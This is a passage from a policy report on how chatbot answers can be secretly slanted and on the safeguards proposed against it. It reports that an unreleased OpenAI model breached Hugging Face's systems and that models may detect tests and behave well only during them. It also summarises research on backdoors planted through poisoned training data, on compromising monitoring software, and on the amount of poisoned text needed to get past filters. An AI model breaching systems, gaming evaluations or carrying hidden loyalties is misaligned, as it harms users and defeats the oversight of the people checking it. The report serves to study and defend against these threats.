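Regulators can avoid much of this by checking what a company told its users rather than whether the answers were true. If a law required the owner to publish the system prompt with the date of every change, an inspector could compare the published text with the one in use. If the owner's line about rent control were missing from the published text, that would be a violation whether or not rent control makes housing scarcer. The same would apply to undisclosed payments that affect an answer and undisclosed rules that rank certain publishers first. In each case, a Republican and a Democratic inspector should reach the same result.

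The order against "woke AI" contains both kinds of rule. A developer may include ideological judgements if the user asks for them or can readily see them, and it can show it has been open about them by disclosing its system prompt or test results. Officials can apply that part without deciding what is true. But the order also requires truthful answers to factual questions, and the agency buying the model has to judge whether the answers are true.

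Disclosure works less well when the slant doesn't come from a text short enough to publish. A developer who shapes a model with a million example replies can't print them above an answer, and any summary will involve the same argument about what is neutral. Somebody also has to decide which of the thousands of choices behind a model to tell users about. The FTC's position is that developers should disclose any that depart from what users reasonably expect, which again raises the question of what an accurate answer would be.

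An agency can also use the wording of a notice for political ends. Under the FTC proposal, a company the agency accuses of steering could keep its answer if it prominently told users that it was pursuing a goal other than accuracy. If the answer was accurate, the notice would mislead people. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment suggests that such a notice would also make people less likely to believe the answer, so an agency could use one to discredit an answer it disliked without changing the answer itself.

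## What other safeguards have been proposed?

A law could require companies to publish their system prompts, which two already do voluntarily, with mixed results. Most of the other proposed safeguards also depend on the companies' cooperation.

### Publishing the instructions

Anthropic has published the system prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024 and logs changes to them. xAI promised in May 2025 to do the same for Grok, saying the public could "give feedback to every prompt change that we make to Grok" (quoted in IT-Online). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta publish no system prompts, according to the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, a report card on AI companies from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

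xAI has only partly kept its promise. When it explained the "MechaHitler" posts two months later, one of the lines it blamed was missing from the prompts it had published, as Willison noticed. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically as it goes live. By July 2026, xAI hadn't updated the public copy since December 2025.

Anthropic's published record has a different gap. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the text published for current models is one version, used in some chats with web search turned off, and the versions used with search turned on aren't published. Questions about local candidates usually need a search, so outsiders usually can't read the instructions behind answers that can matter in an election.

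An owner could also publish one prompt and run another. Outsiders can partly check for this in a public repository where Ásgeir Thor Johnson collects chatbots' system prompts. O'Reilly points out that anyone can follow the changes there. Banerjee and Aarne want future security standards to include a stronger check called attestation, which would prove to users that they are getting the model version and system prompt the company claims. This could work by comparing hashes, short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters the file. Attestation would expose a secret line about rent control in the prompt, but it wouldn't reveal a slant that the company had trained into the model before publishing its hash.

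### Approval, records and whistleblowers

xAI's review process didn't stop whoever changed Grok's prompt in May 2025. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person approve each new model and each edit to the training data, with a log of who approved a model, how they tested it and how it should behave.

The same rule for system prompts would stop a lone engineer from changing them, as long as software enforces it. It would work less well against the well-meaning staff in the first section, who wanted to tell tenants that rent control reduces housing supply, because the colleague asked to approve their line might be as worried about the housing shortage as they are. It also wouldn't stop an owner, who can tell both people to sign.

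Banerjee and Aarne propose keeping training data, and the logs of changes to it, in storage that nobody can overwrite. This wouldn't prevent a change, but it would make the person responsible easier to find. They concede that many such measures slow engineers down, so companies are reluctant to adopt them. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee suggests that a company could also search its staff's chats with AI research assistants, since anyone planting a sophisticated loyalty in a model will probably tell an assistant to do the work. The search might miss an engineer who only adds a sentence to a system prompt, because that doesn't require an assistant.

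An employee willing to speak out may be the most useful safeguard against manipulation ordered by a company's owner. The Future of Life Institute scored companies' whistleblowing policies out of 10, using 29 criteria. Anthropic got 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. Companies scored zero on any criterion for which they gave no information, so a low score can reflect secrecy as well as a bad policy. One criterion was a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, which an engineer would need if the owner had ordered the manipulation. Google and OpenAI got full marks for this, and Anthropic, Meta and xAI got zero.

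Whistleblower laws offer little extra help. California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 protect employees who report a danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the statute itself. They probably would not protect an employee who reported that an AI system was giving slanted answers about rent control.

### Cleaning the training data

An operator can block a bad website from its chatbot's searches, but DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) warns that there is no such remedy for propaganda in the training data, so safeguards have to be applied before training.

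Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record the web address and date of every document they collect, and which model wrote any machine-generated text. If a model later turned out to be slanted, investigators could use these records to trace the documents responsible. Outsiders can rarely tell how well companies do this, because companies still disclose little about where their data comes from, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

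Developers also filter suspicious text out of training data, but a filter has to be extremely accurate to stop a determined attacker. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in an experiment using 250 documents, which contained about 287,000 tokens. Banerjee and Aarne consider a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, with a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. The attacker would then need a thousand times as much poisoned text, about 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029% of the training data. If the filter caught 99%, the attacker would need about 29 million tokens.

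Filters also remove good text. One that wrongly rejected 1% of clean text would throw away a trillion tokens to catch those 287 million. The calculation assumes that 250 documents would still be enough in a model of about 5 trillion parameters, far larger than any Souly's team tested. It also concerns backdoors, whereas an ordinary-looking article against rent control contains nothing for a filter to detect.

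Attackers who know how a filter works can write text that gets past it, so Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping its design secret and dividing the work between teams. They admit that this concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole system. It can therefore make manipulation by an insider easier.

### Choosing which sites a chatbot reads

GDI proposes giving chatbots an exclusion list of sites that it attributes to hostile states. It tested a list of 191 sites on Claude by asking it 34 questions with and without the list. The listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the 34 answers without the list and for one with it. But Claude agreed with the contested claim about as often either way, in 10 answers in one condition and 13 in the other. GDI says the test was too small to show a difference.

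One likely reason is that other sites repeat the same claims. GDI's comparison of models is consistent with this. GDI saw Claude read the Russian state outlets TASS and Sputnik but never saw Mistral use the main state outlets, yet Mistral presented contested claims as true more often. If Alyukov and colleagues are right that data voids explain most of the problem, removing a bad page does not fill the gap, and the chatbot needs to tell the user that it found nothing reliable.

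Whoever keeps the list gains power over the answers. The February 2025 instruction that shielded Elon Musk and Donald Trump in Grok's searches was a kind of exclusion list. GDI is a controversial candidate to keep one. Wikiwand's *Global Disinformation Index* notes that it has faced allegations of political bias and gets some of its funding from companies that license its list. The US government barred its chief executive, Clare Melford, from entering the country under an immigration policy. According to GDI, a federal court put that policy on hold in 2026.

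A narrower list, published by the operator and limited to state-owned outlets, would be easier to defend because anyone could check an entry without judging whether the site's articles were true. It would miss sites that hide their owners, such as the Kalamazoo Beacon. GDI accepts that a chatbot can cite a state outlet if it names the source and gives context, so a label might do as much good as a ban, with less risk of abuse.

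AI companies can also steer chatbots towards sources they trust, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's partnerships with Democracy Works didn't stop their chatbots from making errors about elections in 2026. A partner that supplies polling places and deadlines can't help with a question about a county candidate's record, which is the kind of topic where data voids occur. The think tank FDD (2026) says chatbots often send users to state media because major Western outlets charge readers or block AI companies' crawlers. More licensing deals would help, but they would also give AI companies more say over which publishers reach the public.

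### Testers from outside the company

Banerjee and Aarne want a standing test of political answers, which would need someone independent to run it. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman argue that the US government is badly placed to do this because all of its bodies now equipped to evaluate the most advanced models are in the executive branch. Those bodies have good reasons to check models for loyalty to a company or to China, but none to check for loyalty to the president.

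The executive branch also has leverage over the companies through contracts, export licences for chips and antitrust cases. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a term normally reserved for foreign entities, after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued. A government could apply the same pressure over a chatbot's answers, although that dispute was about military uses of AI.

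Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up an independent technical team, perhaps by reviving its Office of Technology Assessment, which closed in 1995. The team would have legal authority to test the models that officials use and the commercial versions, and would report to Congress and, where possible, the public. They suggest that independent researchers start testing the public versions in the meantime. If this becomes routine, a company that later blocks the testers will attract attention.

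Congress has political interests too, so the team would need protection from its funders. It would also need access to model weights and training data, since testers who can only ask questions often miss narrow changes. A company can also adjust its model to do well on any fixed set of public questions. Testers could keep some questions secret and change them regularly, but outsiders would then have to trust the testers.

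### Four proposals for the US government

Banerjee and Aarne's report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommends four programmes on tampering with AI systems generally, including sabotage and hidden loyalties.

1. **Practice attacks.** Intelligence agencies would try to break into AI companies' systems, while private security firms tried to poison models on isolated test equipment. One or two companies would volunteer at first, and by the third year participation could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts. The model is a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team showed how vulnerable US military networks were. The results would be secret, apart from anonymised lessons.
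2. **Voluntary security standards.** NIST would write three levels of protection. The lowest would defend against criminals and rogue employees with up to about $1 million to spend, and the highest against states that spend close to $1 billion on one operation.
3. **A centre for sharing warnings.** The Department of Homeland Security would run it, and companies and security agencies would tell each other about attacks. The companies would need legal protection, since competitors who share information can break antitrust law.
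4. **Research programmes.** Government research agencies would fund work on detecting tampered models, securing the computers that train them, and using models safely even if somebody may have tampered with them.

These programmes would hinder foreign spies and rogue employees. They would offer little protection against an owner, who could take part in every exercise and still order the line about rent control, and even less against the US government, which would run all four programmes and keep much of what it learned secret.

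### Research on hidden loyalties

Kwon and colleagues call secret loyalties neglected and argue that existing defences have gaps that only research can close. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* summarises the gaps. Checks on training data can miss text that looks innocent but instils a loyalty. A model may detect a test and behave well during it. Software that monitors a model can also be compromised. In one experiment, 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in such a monitor.

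One proposal sets out five lines of research. Researchers would build models with known loyalties to practise on, and measure how well existing detection methods find those loyalties. They would also study which ways of planting a loyalty are practical, how to protect the monitoring software, and how to find and remove a loyalty without knowing its trigger. Because building such models is risky, one of its authors suggests publishing the results without explaining how to make the models.

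Unlike most safety problems, an AI system's secret loyalty has a beneficiary, so testers can work through a list of suspects. Banerjee estimates that there are about 25 high-priority suspects, mainly company leaders and senior officials, and perhaps 500 to 2,000 counting every insider with access to training systems. Checking them is far more manageable than testing every topic in every district, but the list wouldn't include a local landlord who had paid for slanted answers.

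Kwon and colleagues also ask companies to apply strict access controls to their training systems, "including for executives". Few other safeguards target owners so directly, but an owner would have to agree to this one.

### Several chatbots, or a public one

A person who plants a loyalty in one company's AI is unlikely to have planted the same one in its rivals' AIs. Banerjee therefore suggests having Claude, Gemini and GPT check one another's work. The proposals by Kwon and by Banerjee and Aarne both include governments buying from several developers. The method fails if one actor plants the same loyalty at every company, or if one company gets so far ahead that no rival can check its AI. Banerjee thinks the second is more likely than not.

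Having several providers also has drawbacks. Each has to pay for its own training, and companies competing for users may be tempted to flatter them or release models before testing them properly. Users still need a reason to compare the providers' answers.

A publicly run chatbot would give people an alternative that doesn't depend on a company's owner. Switzerland has built part of one with Apertus, an open language model with documented training data that two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025. Running a service good enough to attract millions of users would cost much more, and building it on someone else's open model would bring in that model's biases. The government paying for it might also interfere. Public broadcasters face the same risk, and the usual remedy is long-term funding and a board that ministers can't easily dismiss, though this works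 better in some countries than in others.

### Who would still get through

In the table below, a foreign state that publishes propaganda counts as an outsider. "Government" means one with power over the company.

| Safeguard | Outsider | Employee | Owner | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published prompts and change logs | No | Yes, if publication is automatic | Only with proof that the published prompt is the one in use | Same as for the owner |
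| Approval by more than one person | No | Yes, unless the approver agrees | No | No |
| Tamper-proof records | Helps trace poisoned data | Yes, as a deterrent | Only if an outsider can demand them | Only if a court or another independent body can |
| Whistleblower protection | No | Partly | Partly | Partly, if reports can go outside the government |
| Data records and filters | Partly | Partly | No | No |
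| Exclusion lists | Known sites only | No | No | No, and it could write the list |
| Trusted election sources | Partly | No | No | No |
| Independent testers with inside access | Partly | Partly | Partly | Only if it doesn't control them |
| The Institute's four programmes | Yes, in part | Yes, in part | No | No |
| Several providers | Partly | Yes, if people compare | Yes, if people compare | Only if some are beyond its reach |

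The owner is the least constrained, because an owner needs only a few employees to cooperate and keep quiet. The table lists even fewer safeguards against a government, but a government usually needs a company to carry out its wishes, and the company can refuse publicly, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon.

The owner also decides whether most of these safeguards exist. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the largest AI companies have weakened key safety commitments, and xAI stopped updating its public prompts and needed no one's permission to do so. If an owner and a government want a chatbot to give the same answers, users depend mainly on employees willing to leak and on chatbots run from other countries.

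## How much has public debate addressed it?

Reporters, regulators and voters are more likely to act on an employee's leak of a secret instruction if they already know why a chatbot's answers matter. Several writers think the subject has had far too little attention, though they don't all have the same audience in mind.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* is aimed at technical AI researchers. When Kwon and colleagues call secret loyalties a "distinct, neglected threat", they mean that too few people are working on ways to find and remove them, not that the public has never heard of the problem. One of their examples is a model that consulted a particular person's views before answering some political questions. That description fits Grok 4 and Elon Musk, a case technology sites reported within days.

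Researchers who urge others to prioritise a subject have an obvious reason to call it neglected, but there is some support for the claim. Jailbreaks have a shared benchmark from an industry consortium, while in May 2026 the same researchers were still asking, in *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, for shared tests for loyalty to particular people or organisations. The work also comes from a fairly small group of people. For example, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Conflict of interest* takes its three types of hidden objective from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

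Banerjee and Aarne, who wrote the Institute's report, are thinking mainly of governments and companies. Security engineers try to protect a system's confidentiality (keeping secrets secret), integrity (preventing unauthorized changes) and availability (keeping the system working when people need it). In AI, they write, confidentiality gets some attention, for instance in a RAND report on securing model weights, and market forces encourage availability, but integrity gets "insufficient attention". This is plausible, since customers complain when a chatbot goes down but can't complain about a change they don't see.

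Even so, Banerjee and Aarne also leave a gap. Their table of attackers has rows for nation states, insiders, terrorists and AI systems that pursue their own goals. The insider acts from ideology, a grievance or foreign recruitment, and risks prosecution. An owner who tells an engineer to add a line about rent control fits none of these rows.

On 2 November 2026, Werdmuller wrote that there "hasn't been enough discussion" of reference sites built to influence chatbots. By then this was hard to defend, at least in the United States. Werdmuller was commenting on a Washington Post investigation published three days earlier, and NPR had recently exposed the fake local news sites that promoted candidates in the midterms.

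### What the official documents cover

Governments and AI companies publish documents describing the dangers they are preparing for. Because these documents influence what companies check, they are a better guide than the number of news stories to whether manipulation of AI answers has been neglected.

The broadest report is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition of a report that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed to it. It has a section on manipulation, but that section mainly concerns persuasive material that AI systems generate, such as propaganda and scam emails. Its reasons for expecting limited effects are that getting such material in front of people often costs more than producing it, and that AI companies investigating influence operations found little evidence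 that people had shared the results widely. A chatbot's operator doesn't have this difficulty, because users already come to the chatbot with questions.

A box in the section on cyberattacks discusses changes to the model itself. Bengio and colleagues define tampering as interfering with a system's development to alter its behaviour in use. They say it could insert backdoors or "hidden objectives", and that some researchers fear it could give a small group covert influence over very capable models. But nobody has established that tampering is feasible in practice, and researchers disagree about whether security measures will be enough to prevent it. The box also mentions prompt injection and the corruption of databases that an AI system relies on, so it covers some attacks by outsiders. It is less clear where an owner who edits a finished chatbot's system prompt would fit.

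The 2026 edition is narrower than the 2025 one, which also covered bias. It concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and adding a slanted sentence to a system prompt doesn't require frontier capabilities.

OpenAI used to track persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, the process it uses to manage capabilities that could cause severe harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limited tracking to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement qualified, but persuasion didn't. Deliberately manipulated answers would probably fail the same test because they are hard to measure and private control over public information is not new, although their effect on an election would be hard to reverse.

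OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, through limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and through investigations into misuse. The limits and investigations apply to customers. Only the Model Spec, which OpenAI writes itself, concerns what the company trains its models to do.

Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that including persuasion was one of the best things about the earlier version, and that other companies' frameworks lacked it.

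Manipulation then returned to several companies' lists of risks. Google DeepMind added it to its framework in September 2025, and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) includes it in the appendix on capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, also includes manipulation. Its four risk categories match those in the EU's code of practice. However, OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, which suggests that manipulation came back mainly because European rules required it.

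Google DeepMind is concerned with someone misusing a model to change people's beliefs in conversation. A company could satisfy a rule based on this concern by testing how persuasive its model is, without checking whether its own staff had slanted the answers.

Governments have concentrated on other dangers. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies, including Musk, signed a voluntary accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The auditor and the committee could help against an owner who wanted to slant a chatbot's answers, but the risks the accord names are cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack into other systems.

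On 30 November Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails: people should be able to step in when AI goes wrong, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should be able to check their work, and AI should stay out of the hands of "bad actors". Openness and independent checks would help against secret instructions to a chatbot if anyone applied them to such instructions, but human control wouldn't, because a chatbot following a secret instruction is doing what a human told it to do.

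Recent AI security incidents help explain why manipulated answers, such as a slanted one about a ballot measure, get less attention. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that AI tools had just enabled a cyberattack on Britain's welfare department. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, concentrates on containing and monitoring models that might misbehave.

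| Document | Date | Does it name deliberate changes to a model's answers? | Closest subject or wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | February 2026 | Yes, briefly | "Tampering" and "hidden objectives" |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | No | Persuasion, which it moved elsewhere |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Not directly | "Harmful manipulation" |
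| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | February 2026 | Not directly | "Harmful manipulation" |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Since September 2025 | Not directly | Misuse of a model to change beliefs |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | As of April 2025 | No | None; Mowshowitz says other companies' frameworks lacked persuasion |
| White House accord | September 2026 | No | "Alignment" |
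| UK prime minister's statement | November 2026 | No | "Bad actors" |

### What the press and regulators discussed in 2026

Outsiders' attempts to influence chatbots have had a good deal of coverage. Besides the election sites and the Russian operations, The Guardian reported in August that a supposed US think tank was trying to prime chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* reports that the think tank's website published a hundred "reports" in nine days, 73 of them within two days and none with a byline. Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, a US foreign policy think tank, found that an advertising firm had created the site and the Israeli government had paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. It is unclear how many chatbot answers the effort changed.

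Anika Collier Navaroli's column answers a question about "poisoned" chatbots, so the worry has evidently reached newsrooms. But she overstates the danger when she writes that once a chatbot takes in something from the web, the company keeps it forever and it becomes part of the model's training data. A page that a chatbot finds through search doesn't automatically go into training, although Souly and colleagues' experiments suggest that a few hundred planted documents can be enough to create a backdoor if they do get in.

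Marketing tricks are easy to report because anyone can repeat them. Felix Norton, who works in generative engine optimisation, posted a tongue-in-cheek claim on LinkedIn to be South Africa's leading expert in the field. Three days later, Google's AI Overviews was repeating the claim and citing the post. Norton argued in the Daily Maverick in September 2026 that people had spent years worrying about facts AI invents, and should also worry about material planted for it to find. That account of public concern fits 2024 better than the autumn of 2026.

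In May, Nature published Waight and colleagues' paper on state media's influence on AI models, though that influence was probably unintentional. The FTC's proposal on steered answers drew comments from groups as far apart as the ACLU and the Cato Institute. Most press coverage is about manipulation by outsiders, while the FTC debate concerns what companies do to their own models. But commenters mostly dispute whether the FTC may judge accuracy, and say less about how anyone would discover a secret instruction.

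OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published election policies before the midterms. In its policy, quoted by NPR, OpenAI says ChatGPT is designed not to "conceal relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge them in a particular direction". This comes closer to ruling out manipulated answers than the categories in OpenAI's safety frameworks do. Microsoft and SpaceX did not publish election policies. SpaceX now runs Grok, the chatbot with the longest public record of such incidents. Meta's policy did not mention its chatbot.

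The press has also given plenty of coverage to the owners of AI companies, but nearly all of it has been about Musk, who announced that he wanted to change Grok's answers. Reporters have had no similar announcement to follow up at other companies.

| Part of the problem | Who discusses it | What a reporter can show readers |
|---|---|---|
| State propaganda aimed at chatbots | News outlets, think tanks, a NATO centre | The websites, and occasionally leaked plans |
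| Marketing and spam | Technology journalists, Google | A false claim that a chatbot repeats |
| Political slant | News outlets, officials, campaign groups | Two answers side by side |
| Orders from an owner | News outlets, about Grok | The owner's public posts and, sometimes, the prompt |
| A rogue employee | Mostly security researchers, apart from the Grok cases | Usually little until the company admits it |
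| A hidden change to one narrow subject | Mostly security researchers | Nothing so far |

### What polls can tell us

News coverage isn't a reliable guide to what the public worries about. Pollsters often ask about AI and misinformation, bias or jobs, which are different from manipulated answers. Among the surveys described earlier, the closest result is the National Conference on Citizenship's finding that only about 22% of people had much confidence that AI would be neutral about candidates. Some of the doubters may think chatbots absorb bias from the web, and others may think an owner dictates the answers, but the result doesn't show how many hold each view.

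A better survey question would describe the act, for instance by asking how likely it is that a company has secretly changed its chatbot's answers on a political subject. Researchers could then ask the same about governments, advertisers and people who publish web pages. They would also need to ask about ordinary mistakes for comparison, because people who distrust AI in general will probably rate everything as likely.

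In an experiment by Orchinik and Rand, a short notice that models can be told to manipulate people roughly halved a model's effect on opinions. This hints that most participants did not already have the possibility in mind, since the notice would probably have done much less if they had.

### Why the hidden parts get less attention

A journalist who suspects a hidden change to an AI system's answers has nobody to interview. Banerjee similarly argues that the most successful sabotage operations are the ones nobody hears about, because victims are reluctant to admit that someone compromised their systems and attackers have no reason to publicize them. A tenant who reads a slanted answer about rent control is even less likely to speak up, because they don't know that anything has happened.

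Party politics also hinders the debate. In the United States, Republican officials complain about "woke AI", while many of their opponents complain about Musk. People who see the FTC's proposal as a pretext for political pressure have a reason to play down the whole problem, including the real part. Musk's admirers have a similar reason to dismiss what happened to Grok.

This argument partly repeats earlier ones about newspaper owners, search rankings and fake news, so many people will feel they have had it before. That makes it easy to miss what has changed. For example, a slanted AI answer leaves no public copy.

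The subject has no agreed name. When an engineer secretly alters a model in training, Bengio and colleagues call it "tampering", Banerjee and Aarne call it an attack on "integrity", and the FTC might call it "suppression of accuracy". Journalists tend to write about "poisoning". Someone who follows one of these discussions can easily miss the others, which may be why writers in several of them think the subject is neglected.

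### Do modest effects deserve modest attention?

A sceptic could accept all this and still think the present level of attention is about right. Bengio and colleagues found limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread in the real world, or that it works better there than content written by people. They also cite a finding that only about 1% of content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. No one has shown that a change in an AI system's answer changed a vote.

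This is a good reason to give shifted answers lower priority than cyberattacks, but a weaker reason to leave them off the official lists altogether. Much of the reassuring evidence comes from companies' investigations of people who misuse their products, which would not find a change that the company had made itself. Adding the subject to existing checks would also take little effort, since the outside auditors due to examine companies under the White House accord could ask for a log of changes to the system prompt.

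More publicity could do some harm. Alyukov and colleagues warn that it can make the Kremlin look more powerful than it is, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's evidence suggests that more stories about which party chatbots favour could make people less willing to accept accurate answers. Regular testing is less likely to do such harm. The New York Times put the same questions to successive versions of Grok, and a local paper could do the same with questions about its own ballot.
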